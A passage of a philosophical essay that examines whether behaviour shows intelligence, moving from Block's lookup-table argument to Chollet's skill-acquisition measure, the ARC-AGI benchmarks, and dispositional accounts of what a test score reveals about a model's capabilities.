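Most of these strings are gibberish, so 10^2000 is an upper limit on the number of entries. Block starts his own estimate from a psychologist's figure of about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the whole universe at roughly 10^120 bits, so a table of either size could not exist.

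This doesn't save a definition, because a definition has to be right about possible cases as well as actual ones. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried man less than four metres tall, the definition is wrong even though no man will ever reach four metres. Block treats the neo-Turing conception as a claim about what intelligence is, so he needs only a logically possible counterexample.

He also considers the suggestion that the definition is a law of psychology, which would not have to hold in worlds where minds worked differently. He answers that physics, rather than psychology, rules out the table. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tape might fit inside a human head, and people's minds could still work exactly as they do now.

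Some claims about intelligent behaviour apply only to machines that could actually exist. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who read Turing as claiming only that any machine that does well in the imitation game *in the actual world* thinks. A machine too big for the universe is not a counterexample to that claim, and legislators don't need to worry about how their definition of AGI would classify it. The size of the table therefore helps people who use behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't weaken Block's argument against the performance definition.

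### Which replies concede Block's point?

One reply is that the table does contain intelligence, but it belongs to the people who made the table. On this view, the interrogator has detected real thinking and is only mistaken about whose it is. But if whose intelligence it is depends on where the answers came from, then two systems with exactly the same outputs can differ in intelligence, which is what Block wanted to show. The reply also doesn't cover a tape produced by accident.

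The reply might also seem to imply that no computer could be intelligent, since people design every computer. Block responds that a machine with general learning methods could find answers its designers never thought of. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to her parents.

McDermott, by contrast, denies that the machine is obviously stupid. He thinks people call it stupid because they focus on the small program that does the searching and forget about the table. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. Another program could automatically convert it into a table covering every possible hour-long conversation, without anyone having to write the replies. McDermott argues that if we would credit the original model with mental states, we should credit this "optimized" version with them too.

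This is the boldest reply because it challenges the verdict itself. However, it depends on the table's connection with an intelligent program, and a tape that had the same entries by accident would have no such connection. A record of results also probably doesn't have every property of the process that produced it. For example, a printed table of logarithms contains the results of many calculations, but looking up a number in it isn't calculating.

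Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle and adds a condition about storage. Under his "compact conception", a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's table fails this condition because each extra word can multiply the number of conversations it must store by thousands.

Addition shows why limited space matters. A table of every sum of two numbers below a million needs a trillion entries, one for each pair. The method taught in schools needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. It takes up much less space because it uses a structure that all sums share, which is also why it works for numbers above a million. A system that has to fit a huge range of answers into limited space must find shared structure of this kind.

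Shieber then argues that conversation alone can show that a system isn't just a table. To be safe, he raises his estimate of the universe's capacity to 10^200 bits. A table covering every conversation with 670 bits of information would need about 2^670 entries, which is more than 10^200. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. No physically possible table could cover a large fraction of conversations that long.

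Testers can't try all those conversations either, but they can take a random sample. If a machine could handle at most half of the conversations, Shieber calculates that its chance of handling more than three quarters of a random thousand would be about 1 in 10^27.

The compact conception includes a condition on what happens inside the system, so it no longer defines intelligence by output alone. Block made this point about a similar proposal, which he credits to Daniel Dennett. But testers can establish the condition from output plus a little physics, so the conception departs much less from an output-only view of the evidence for intelligence.

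Even so, a system that isn't a table can still lack intelligence. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary person who got bored during a long test. He also imagines a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It wouldn't need an ever-growing table, but he thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either. Block admits that he hasn't fully argued for this conclusion, and it is much less secure than the one about the table, because a complete simulation would have to reproduce, in some form, all the steps of your thinking.

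The reply that stays closest to behaviour is that the table eventually runs out. A machine built for an hour's conversation cannot reply in the sixty-first minute, whereas a person can carry on. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One could respond that death and boredom only interrupt an ability that has no limit of its own. Block argues that this response separates the ability to use language from memory and motivation, which requires describing what goes on inside the speaker.

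A behavioural test that runs past an hour can expose the one-hour machine without any theory of how it works. But for any test length, including a human lifetime, a table that lasts that long is possible. The reply shows that a longer test can expose any given table, but not that behaviour over a lifetime is enough for intelligence.

### The dispute over language models

This argument resurfaced in 2026 when Chen and colleagues inferred intelligence from behaviour. In a comment on Daily Nous, Maudlin illustrates why an answer's origin matters with the example of knowing that a person answered without a phone. Examiners also care about origin, since they ban phones even though a copied answer can read the same as one the student worked out.

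Maudlin goes further, saying that we attribute intelligence to others because we think they are doing something appropriately similar to what we do. He would give more credit to a silicon-based alien than to a computer with the same behaviour, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. When another commenter asked whether output alone could ever persuade him, he said no.

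He also thinks that the size of the table doesn't matter. In his view, language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. We can be confident that the table is unintelligent because we know exactly how it produces each answer. The table shows that some process could give good answers without intelligence, but it remains to be shown that language models use such a process.

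Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce similar behaviour, so matching human behaviour doesn't show that a system has the processes needed for judgement, error correction or reliable generalisation. Their example is a classic 1964 experiment by Herrnstein and Loveland, in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could also sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this success doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the setting in which the pigeons trained.

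They are right not to infer flexible reasoning from the pigeons' success. But the birds weren't just repeating memorised answers, because they succeeded with new photographs. An experimenter could test how far this transfer went by giving them drawings, or photographs in which the people were partly hidden. Those would also be behavioural tests, so the example is a good reason to distrust a narrow test, but a weaker reason to think that behavioural tests in general miss something.

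Their second example has a similar limitation. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, language models often reached the same classifications as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers even when the uncertainty was explicit in the material. This difference matters to users, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour in more detail, since confidence and withheld judgements are outputs too.

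In a letter to *Nature* titled *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. In his view, we are entitled to explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because we have no rival explanation. But people designed language models and know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what the models do. To establish that a machine was intelligent, he argues, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

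If we take this standard literally, it is hard to see how any machine could meet it, because a machine does whatever its mechanism makes it do. In a longer piece, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci says such a proof isn't impossible in principle, but he doesn't describe what one would look like. The standard would also be hard to apply to people. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of brain cells, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent.

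Vannacci may mean only that once we know how the models work, we don't need intelligence to explain what they do. But "optimised to predict the next token" describes how engineers trained a model, not what method the model learned. Suppose engineers train two small models to predict the next digit in worked sums. One memorises the sums, which makes it a lookup table, and the other learns to carry. Vannacci's description fits both equally well. It is also out of date as a full account of training because, as a contributor to Leiter Reports points out, models now also practise on large numbers of new problems and learn from whether their answers are correct.

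Defenders of the models can answer that the mechanisms of human intelligence are largely unknown too. Maudlin and Vannacci both accept this, and Vannacci builds his argument on it. But if we don't know which features of the brain make us intelligent, it is hard for them to say whether a language model lacks those features.

Mechanisms may still matter. Block argued that the findings of cognitive psychology, though crude, were overwhelming evidence that people don't work like his machine. He added that nobody could seriously believe his readers' objections had been recorded in their brains long ago. So we can know a process is of the wrong kind before we know what the right kind is.

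### Must the mechanism be human-like, or must it generalise?

The demand for the right kind of mechanism could mean that the mechanism must resemble ours, or that it must generalise, so that what helps a system with some tasks also helps it with others.

Block rejects the first requirement. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just like us, trade with us and publish in our journals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds process information very differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians weren't intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour, but it doesn't require all intelligent beings to process information in the same way.

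Working the way people do and having a method that generalises are separate requirements, and neither implies the other. A pocket calculator adds in binary, which few people do, but its method generalises within arithmetic, so it gets sums right that nobody has typed into it before. It still isn't intelligent, because the method works only for arithmetic. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables up to 12 is using a human mechanism, but it doesn't generalise even within arithmetic, and the child may be stuck when someone asks for 13 times 14.

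The second requirement also explains what is wrong with Block's table. Erasing its answer to 347 plus 702 would leave its answer to 702 plus 347 unchanged, and adding a new entry would improve no other answer. The machine has a *capability*, since it would reliably succeed in any hour-long conversation, tested or not. But it lacks transfer, because it never uses the replies stored for one remark to respond to a different one. A capability definition therefore has to require transfer explicitly to exclude the table.

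Some objections to language models concern only the first requirement, including Maudlin's appeal to similarity and the finding that models evaluate news sources by different criteria from ours. A system could use very strange criteria and still be able to learn anything you taught it. The pigeon example concerns the second requirement, which is the one that matters for generality.

Behaviour is also a better guide to whether a mechanism generalises than to whether it is human-like. A human-like mechanism and a very different one could give identical answers forever, but a mechanism that doesn't generalise will eventually fail as the tasks change, unless it has every answer stored in advance. If Shieber's estimate is right, no physical system could store enough answers for even one minute of unrestricted conversation.

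## How can transferable capability be defined and measured?

Transfer, which Block's table lacks, comes in degrees. A child who works out 13 times 14 from the multiplication tables she has memorised has gone slightly beyond what she learned, while a pharmacist who teaches herself to fly a plane has gone much further. The two may also have needed very different amounts of practice, so a measure of transferable capability has to account for both how different the new task is from what was already learned and how much practice it took.

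### Why developers can buy skill

Researchers usually measure a machine's skill at specific tasks rather than its transferable capability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it by giving the machine more training data or built-in knowledge.

Developers can make a system perform well on a task by building in rules. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will solve those puzzles too. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

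Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would copy the move from the most similar one in its records. It would hardly generalise, yet with enough records it could play almost any video game well. Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI trained one of them, Five, on 45,000 years of Dota 2 play, and it beat top human players at a version of the game restricted to 16 of more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

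Skill is much better evidence of transferable capability in people than in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the abilities she used would have let her learn many other things. Developers can give a machine the same skill without those abilities.

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how far the tasks required it to generalise.

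### The formula

In simplified form, the intelligence I of a system is

$$I = \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}} \left[ \text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Three of the terms refer to a task's *solution*, the shortest program that performs the task at the chosen skill level.

- The *scope* is the set of tasks over which we are judging the system.
- *Value* is how much we care about skill at a task, and *skill* is the level the system has to reach.
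- P stands for *priors*: the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to practise.
- E stands for *experience*: the relevant new information it receives during practice, divided by the length of the solution.
- GD stands for *generalisation difficulty*. Take the system as it was at the start, together with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. GD is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write.

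The full formula also averages over the courses that practice might take. A task the system never learns adds nothing, so a narrow system gets a low average over a wide scope, even if it quickly learns the few tasks it can.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD) with points on a line. During practice, a system learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than 0", but this rule mislabels a test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Occam's razor favours the shorter program, but Chollet argues that being ready for surprises takes extra information, which the shortest program leaves out. If the shortest program that fits the practice data also works in the test, GD is zero and the system gets no credit for the task.

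A system that can do a task before practising gets almost no credit for it either, because it starts with nearly all of the solution. By this reasoning, Block's table would score close to zero for conversation.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure, I, exactly, as with Legg and Hutter's measure. Someone also has to choose the scope and the values. Chollet accepts this openly. He rejects a single scale for all possible minds and proposes judging machines on the tasks that matter to people. He offers his definition as one that would help researchers build more flexible systems, not as the only true one.

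### Two learners and one game

Suppose two learners reach the same skill in a new game, one after 20 trials and the other after 20,000. The solution is 1,000 bits long. Each learner starts with 100 of those bits, perhaps because it already expects objects to stay where they are, so P is 0.1. GD is 0.5 for both, and value and skill are also the same, so only the fraction can distinguish them.

The fast learner gets the other 900 bits from its 20 trials, so E is 0.9. The slow learner absorbs very little from each trial, and Chollet counts information as new until the system has absorbed it. If an average trial offers the slow learner 4.5 relevant bits that it hasn't yet absorbed, its 20,000 trials add up to 90,000 bits, and E is 90.

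| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 20,000 trials | 0.1 | 90 | 0.5 | about 0.0055 |
| Fast, 20 trials | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast, with 900 bits built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fast, with 998 bits built in | 0.998 | 0.002 | at most 0.002 | at most 0.002 |

With equal priors, the fast learner scores 90 times as high as the slow one. The ratio is 90 rather than 1,000 because the formula measures information rather than the number of trials.

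Suppose the fast learner's developers had built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. The learner still takes 20 trials, but gets only the last 100 bits from them. P + E still equals 1, because the information has moved from practice to priors. But GD can no longer exceed 0.1, since only a tenth of the solution is missing at the start. If GD is 0.05, the score drops to a tenth of what it was. With 998 bits built in, the score is at most 0.002, and the slow learner scores higher. Someone who saw only the games would count 20 trials in all three cases.

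### How far can a system generalise?

Chollet also grades generalisation by how new the situations are. A program that has worked through every position in tic-tac-toe doesn't generalise, because nothing in the game can be new to it. *Local* generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when software trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. *Broad* generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers didn't foresee. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would have it. *Extreme* generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019, living things were the only examples Chollet knew of. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation over the range of tasks that people can experience.

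System B did well only on familiar kinds of task, so it showed local generalisation and little more. System A's results look like at least broad generalisation. But if its developers had prepared it for the unfamiliar tasks, the results may reflect the developers' intelligence instead. Chollet therefore wants test tasks to be new to both the system and its developers.

### Plotting success against difficulty

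Chollet's formula requires a history of what each system knew and practised. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that needs only a set of results and a difficulty rating for each problem. They reasoned that an agent is less general if it fails easy problems while solving harder ones, because this reveals gaps in its abilities. Failing very hard problems doesn't count against its generality, since no agent with limited resources can solve everything.

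They plot the share of problems an agent solves, p, at each level of difficulty, h. The area under this curve is what they call the agent's *capability*, C, in a narrower sense of the word than the usual one. *Generality* is high when the curve stays at the top up to some level of difficulty and then drops straight to zero. They measure departures from this shape with a quantity called spread, S:

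$$C = \int p(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int h\,p(h)\,dh - C^2} \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

Suppose two agents face problems with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, while the second solves half the problems at every level. The area under each agent's curve is 5. For the first agent, the integral in S is 12.5, so S = √(25 − 25) = 0 and the agent's generality is infinite. For the second, the integral is 25, so S = √(50 − 25) = 5 and the agent's generality is 0.2. On a version rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the first agent gets 1, the second gets 0, and an agent that solved only the harder half of the problems would get −1.

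Both agents have the same average score, but the first is much more predictable. If it can solve a problem, you can count on it to solve every easier one.

The researchers applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems. On a maze test, 496 people had a mean rescaled generality of 0.31, and about 13% did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. On a test of continuing letter series, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the 48 people. The programs solved some hard series with the pattern they were built for but failed at easy series with other patterns. On a test of recognising distorted pictures, people were the most general group. People and macaques did consistently well on the easiest pictures, but none of the six neural networks did.

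Overall, people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, although machines were more general on one set of tasks based on collecting rewards. Higher capability did not usually mean lower generality. The two were almost unrelated in the maze test, and people who did better on the letter series also tended to be more general.

All these results depend on how difficulty is rated. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from familiar ones, and the researchers rated each trial's difficulty by how many smells the rat had to remember, up to about 70. Most of the rats had low generality because their accuracy barely changed with the number of smells. The rats may have had gaps in their ability, or the number of smells may not be what makes the task hard. The researchers took the steady accuracy as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity beyond which they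 fail.

The measure also doesn't capture transfer. A developer could program in the answer to every problem up to difficulty 5, and the resulting agent would have infinite generality. The experiments tested skills that the agents already had. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the same curves could describe learning if researchers rated each task by how much exploration and teaching it allowed, but they leave this to future work. As it stands, their measure improves the performance definition by distinguishing patchy from even success, but it doesn't replace a measure of learning.

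### Definitions that require adaptation

Some definitions make learning a condition of intelligence without measuring how efficiently a system learns. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, also defines intelligence as adaptation but requires only that resources be limited. He reserves "general intelligence" for adaptation to an open environment, where nobody has listed the problems in advance and old regularities may stop holding.

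On this view, a search program that tries every possibility isn't intelligent, however hard the problems it solves. A typical machine learning system is intelligent only while it trains. Block's table is never intelligent, because it never changes.

Today's language models are the systems people most want to classify, but Xu's definition doesn't clearly include or exclude them. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, but the model can still pick up a new rule from examples in a conversation. Xu counts a system as adapting if its performance tends to improve and its internal state changes in a consistent direction. Learning within a conversation seems to meet both conditions, although its effects may disappear when the conversation ends. The definition also sets no threshold for how much adaptation is enough.

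### From the formula to puzzles

Chollet couldn't calculate his formula, so he built a test meant to hold the formula's terms roughly steady. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to work out the second one's size and draw it from scratch. In one task, the rule is to extend a diagonal line and make it bounce off a red obstacle, and in another it is to pick out the object that appears most often.

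To limit the role of priors, the tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They contain no words or learned symbols such as arrows. Each task gives only a handful of examples, to limit the role of experience. To make generalisation necessary, people wrote the 1,000 tasks by hand, each with its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private.

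Evidence about human performance was limited at first. Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. Two people later tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the early tasks could also be solved by brute force. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a new set in the same format, with fewer tasks that near-trivial methods could solve. Many of the new tasks combine several rules or steps. More than 400 untrained people tried out the new tasks, and the designers kept only those that at least two people had solved. A typical task took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the first set.

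The designers aimed for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such tasks are good for finding weaknesses in current systems, but they are not a neutral sample of everything a system might need to learn. Part of the gap between people and machines therefore comes from how the designers chose them.

### Games without instructions

In 2019, Chollet suggested that a better test would let the test-taker ask for new examples and would measure how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, comes closer to this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it, over several levels that build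 on one another.

The designers checked that the games differed by comparing the lengths of programs that solved them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had programs press keys at random and rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them for a 90-minute session plus a small bonus for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI systems received the same information, and neither was told it was an ARC test. ARC Prize counts only a person's first run at a game, so that practice doesn't improve the result.

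A game passed if at least two of the ten people finished every level. The foundation's description of the games as 100% solvable by humans is true in this sense, but it doesn't mean that a typical person could finish them all. As many as eight of the ten may have failed a given game, although six or more finished many of the games.

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, and the score is

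$$\text{level score} = \left( \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{system's actions}} \right)^2$$

The score is the squared ratio of human actions to system actions, so if people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A system that finds the answer by trying everything therefore gets almost no credit. The Decoder reported that at launch a system earned nothing extra for beating the human baseline. The foundation later allowed a small bonus.

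Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves without penalty. This fits Chollet's definition, which considers how much a system gets out of its information but not how much computation it uses. The comparison with people is also stricter than it may seem, because the human baseline for each level excludes anyone who got stuck on it.

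### Does it matter how long learning took?

Chen and colleagues reject the idea that efficient learning is part of general intelligence. They say a chess master who needed ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who needed only a year.

This is right about chess, since the length of the two masters' training is irrelevant to who will win. But Chollet asks how each would do at a game neither has played, and their training is relevant evidence for that. We also already know that both masters can learn, because they are human. If the second master were a program with its chess built in, we could not infer from their equal play whether it could learn anything else.

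Chen and colleagues could better reply that a slow learner can still be a general one, so speed seems to affect how intelligent a learner is rather than how general. Chollet's formula combines speed and generality, since a high average can come from learning many tasks at a moderate rate or fewer tasks very quickly. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

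However, when experience is scarce, learning speed limits the range of tasks a system can learn. A learner that needs 20,000 trials can master a video game by replaying it, but it can't learn to treat a disease with only 20 known cases. Because it can't learn any task of this kind, it is less general as well as slower. Chen and colleagues are therefore right about tasks that allow unlimited practice, and Chollet is right about the rest. A definition of general intelligence could leave out efficiency only if all its tasks allowed unlimited practice, or if the system already knew enough to need little practice.

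ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which describes a nearly full score in one set-up, reports that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The games' designers had expected that an AI system would need many more actions than a person even when it finished a game. If the finding holds more widely, counting actions may add less to a simple record of success than the designers hoped.

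### How much did the system already know?

To apply Chollet's formula, we need to know what knowledge a system contained before it encountered the task. Nobody can specify this for a language model trained on much of the internet. Chollet admitted in 2019 that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, so he recommended comparing systems with similar priors. He also wrote that a test of this kind shouldn't be used on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Taken strictly, this would rule out every large language model, since they all contain far more than core knowledge. One could count a model's training data as experience instead of priors, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because the formula adds the two together and Chollet wanted tests to control both.

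Chollet and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but its reasoning included references to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. They concluded that its training had included a good deal of ARC data, but they couldn't tell how much this had helped.

People bring unmeasured knowledge too. An adult playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has decades of experience and may have played hundreds of video games. The designers avoided resemblances to existing games, but an experienced player still knows to look for a goal and to expect each level to build on the last. So even the person who learns a game in 20 trials could be closer to the third row of the table above than to the second.

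A system's existing knowledge limits what a single score can establish, but it doesn't make the definition of transferable capability meaningless. Researchers can change the task so that this knowledge is less useful. Chollet suggested training a system on one game and then measuring how much experience it needs to master related games that its developers have never seen. A system trained on Dota 2, for example, might have to learn League of Legends. This wouldn't measure what the system already knew, but its developers couldn't have prepared it for the particular games in the test.

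### Is it only skill at ARC puzzles?

Solving ARC puzzles is itself a skill, so developers may be able to train models in it like any other. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same format, then check the answers, train the model on the successful reasoning and repeat the process, perhaps millions of times. Eventually, any private puzzle will be close to one the model has practised. The model then needs only local generalisation to solve puzzles that were meant to require broad generalisation. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two sets, whether or not anyone intended it.

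It defended against this in ARC-AGI-3 by deliberately making the private games different from the public ones. It also distrusts results that depend on a specially made *harness*, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. In one version of a public game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness supplied something the first game needed, but this didn't help even in another game with the same format.

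Researchers also disagree about which ability the format tests. The designers meant the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation takes the 97.1% as evidence against this kind of explanation, because the model succeeded even though it received its grids in the usual format. But the Duke harness let the model write code to select and transform what it had seen. That could have helped with perception as well as planning, so the result doesn't show which of them determines performance.

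If the difficulty does lie in perception, a system with a low score could still be a good learner that reads grids badly. A high score may reflect an ability that doesn't extend beyond small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. Psychologists check for this by seeing whether a test predicts success at other things. In 2019, Chollet listed the lack of such a check among ARC's weaknesses and proposed large studies of people, followed by studies of machines once any could solve the tasks. He warned that his hopes for ARC might fail as earlier hopes for chess had, when researchers expected that a machine would need the full range of human reasoning to play it.

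## When does a test score show what a system is capable of?

The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the model. A capability is what a system *would* reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, so it can stay the same while the score changes. If a capability were only a record of successes, we would have two records and no answer to whether Opus could play the game. Philosophers were debating how to understand "would", "reliably" and "suitable" long before anyone applied these words to language models.

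### Abilities and what gets in their way

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that intelligence is a disposition, like brittleness. A glass is brittle if it would shatter when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Unlike brittleness, which shows itself in one way, intelligence can show itself in indefinitely many. To find out whether a marksman who hits the bull's-eye was skilled or lucky, Ryle wrote, we would consider his other shots, his excuses when he misses and the advice he gives his neighbour. A high benchmark score is likewise only one sign of intelligence.

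The simplest account of such dispositions is the *conditional analysis*, which holds that a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) attributes the idea to David Hume and collects cases that pose problems for it.

A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. Because she did try, it is false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, yet she is able to sink putts like that. A poor darts player may hit the bullseye once without having the ability to hit it. Both cases suggest that ability depends on how often someone succeeds over many attempts, which is why "reliably" belongs in the definition.

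Keith Lehrer's example is a harder problem for the conditional analysis. A man has a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood, and he can't bring himself to choose to take one. The analysis counts him as able to take a red sweet because he would take one if he chose to, but most people would say he can't.

The most important case for testing machines is *masking*, in which something prevents a disposition from showing. A crystal glass stuffed with packing foam is still fragile, even though the foam would keep it from breaking if struck. Because a disposition can survive a mask, some philosophers define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems.

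A person who is prevented from doing something can't do it, in the ordinary sense of "can't", but may still have the general ability to do it. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability to serve there and then. A test gives direct evidence only of what a system can do in the conditions of the test. To conclude from a low score that a system lacks a general ability, testers need some reason to think that nothing prevented the system from using it.

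### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related distinction in 1965 between *competence*, what a speaker knows of her language, and *performance*, what she does with it on a given occasion. Most English speakers stumble over "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale". They know the rule that builds the sentence, since they have no trouble with "The rat the cat chased was grey", but they run out of working memory. Someone who speaks no Mandarin can't understand a Mandarin sentence because she doesn't know the language, so extra memory wouldn't help.

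Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends distinguishing performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They know that things fall but are too clumsy to show it when they handle toys. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, which might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, a failure that his vocal tract couldn't explain.

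Firestone reports both outcomes with machines too. Image-recognition networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they could answer only by picking from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. In another case, researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million examples. Firestone could find no restriction on the networks' answers or mismatch in the task that explained this, and concluded that these 2018 networks really lacked the competence.

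A fair comparison sometimes requires different conditions for different subjects. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and adults money, because money wouldn't motivate a rat. Similarly, an instruction or piece of software that suits one AI model may hinder another. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a finding by Hu and Frank that incidental demands of a task can mask a language model's capabilities.

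### What it means for a model to try

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a golfer's intention to sink a putt. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis so that it doesn't need one. They say a model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. Harding and Sharadin call being directed at the task "trying", without implying that the model wants anything.

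They also propose a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Testers change a question in a way that matters to the task and check that the answer changes, then change it in a way that doesn't matter and check that the answer stays the same. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever came next, it would still answer 23 + 34 correctly. But it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, because it was following the instruction and its first answer was correct only by coincidence.

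A model can pass the test for trying and still give a wrong answer. For example, a model that adds without carrying will give 52 for 27 + 35, instead of 62. It passes the test because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording.

Suppose a model is given 100 sums, refuses 20, and gets 76 of the other 80 right. Its success rate when it tries is 95%, and the refusals don't count against its ability to add. If it had tried only four sums and got them all right, its rate would be 100%, but this would be very weak evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to be more cautious the more outputs they discard. They also want testers to decide how to recognise an attempt before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone could discard every wrong answer by claiming the model wasn't really trying.

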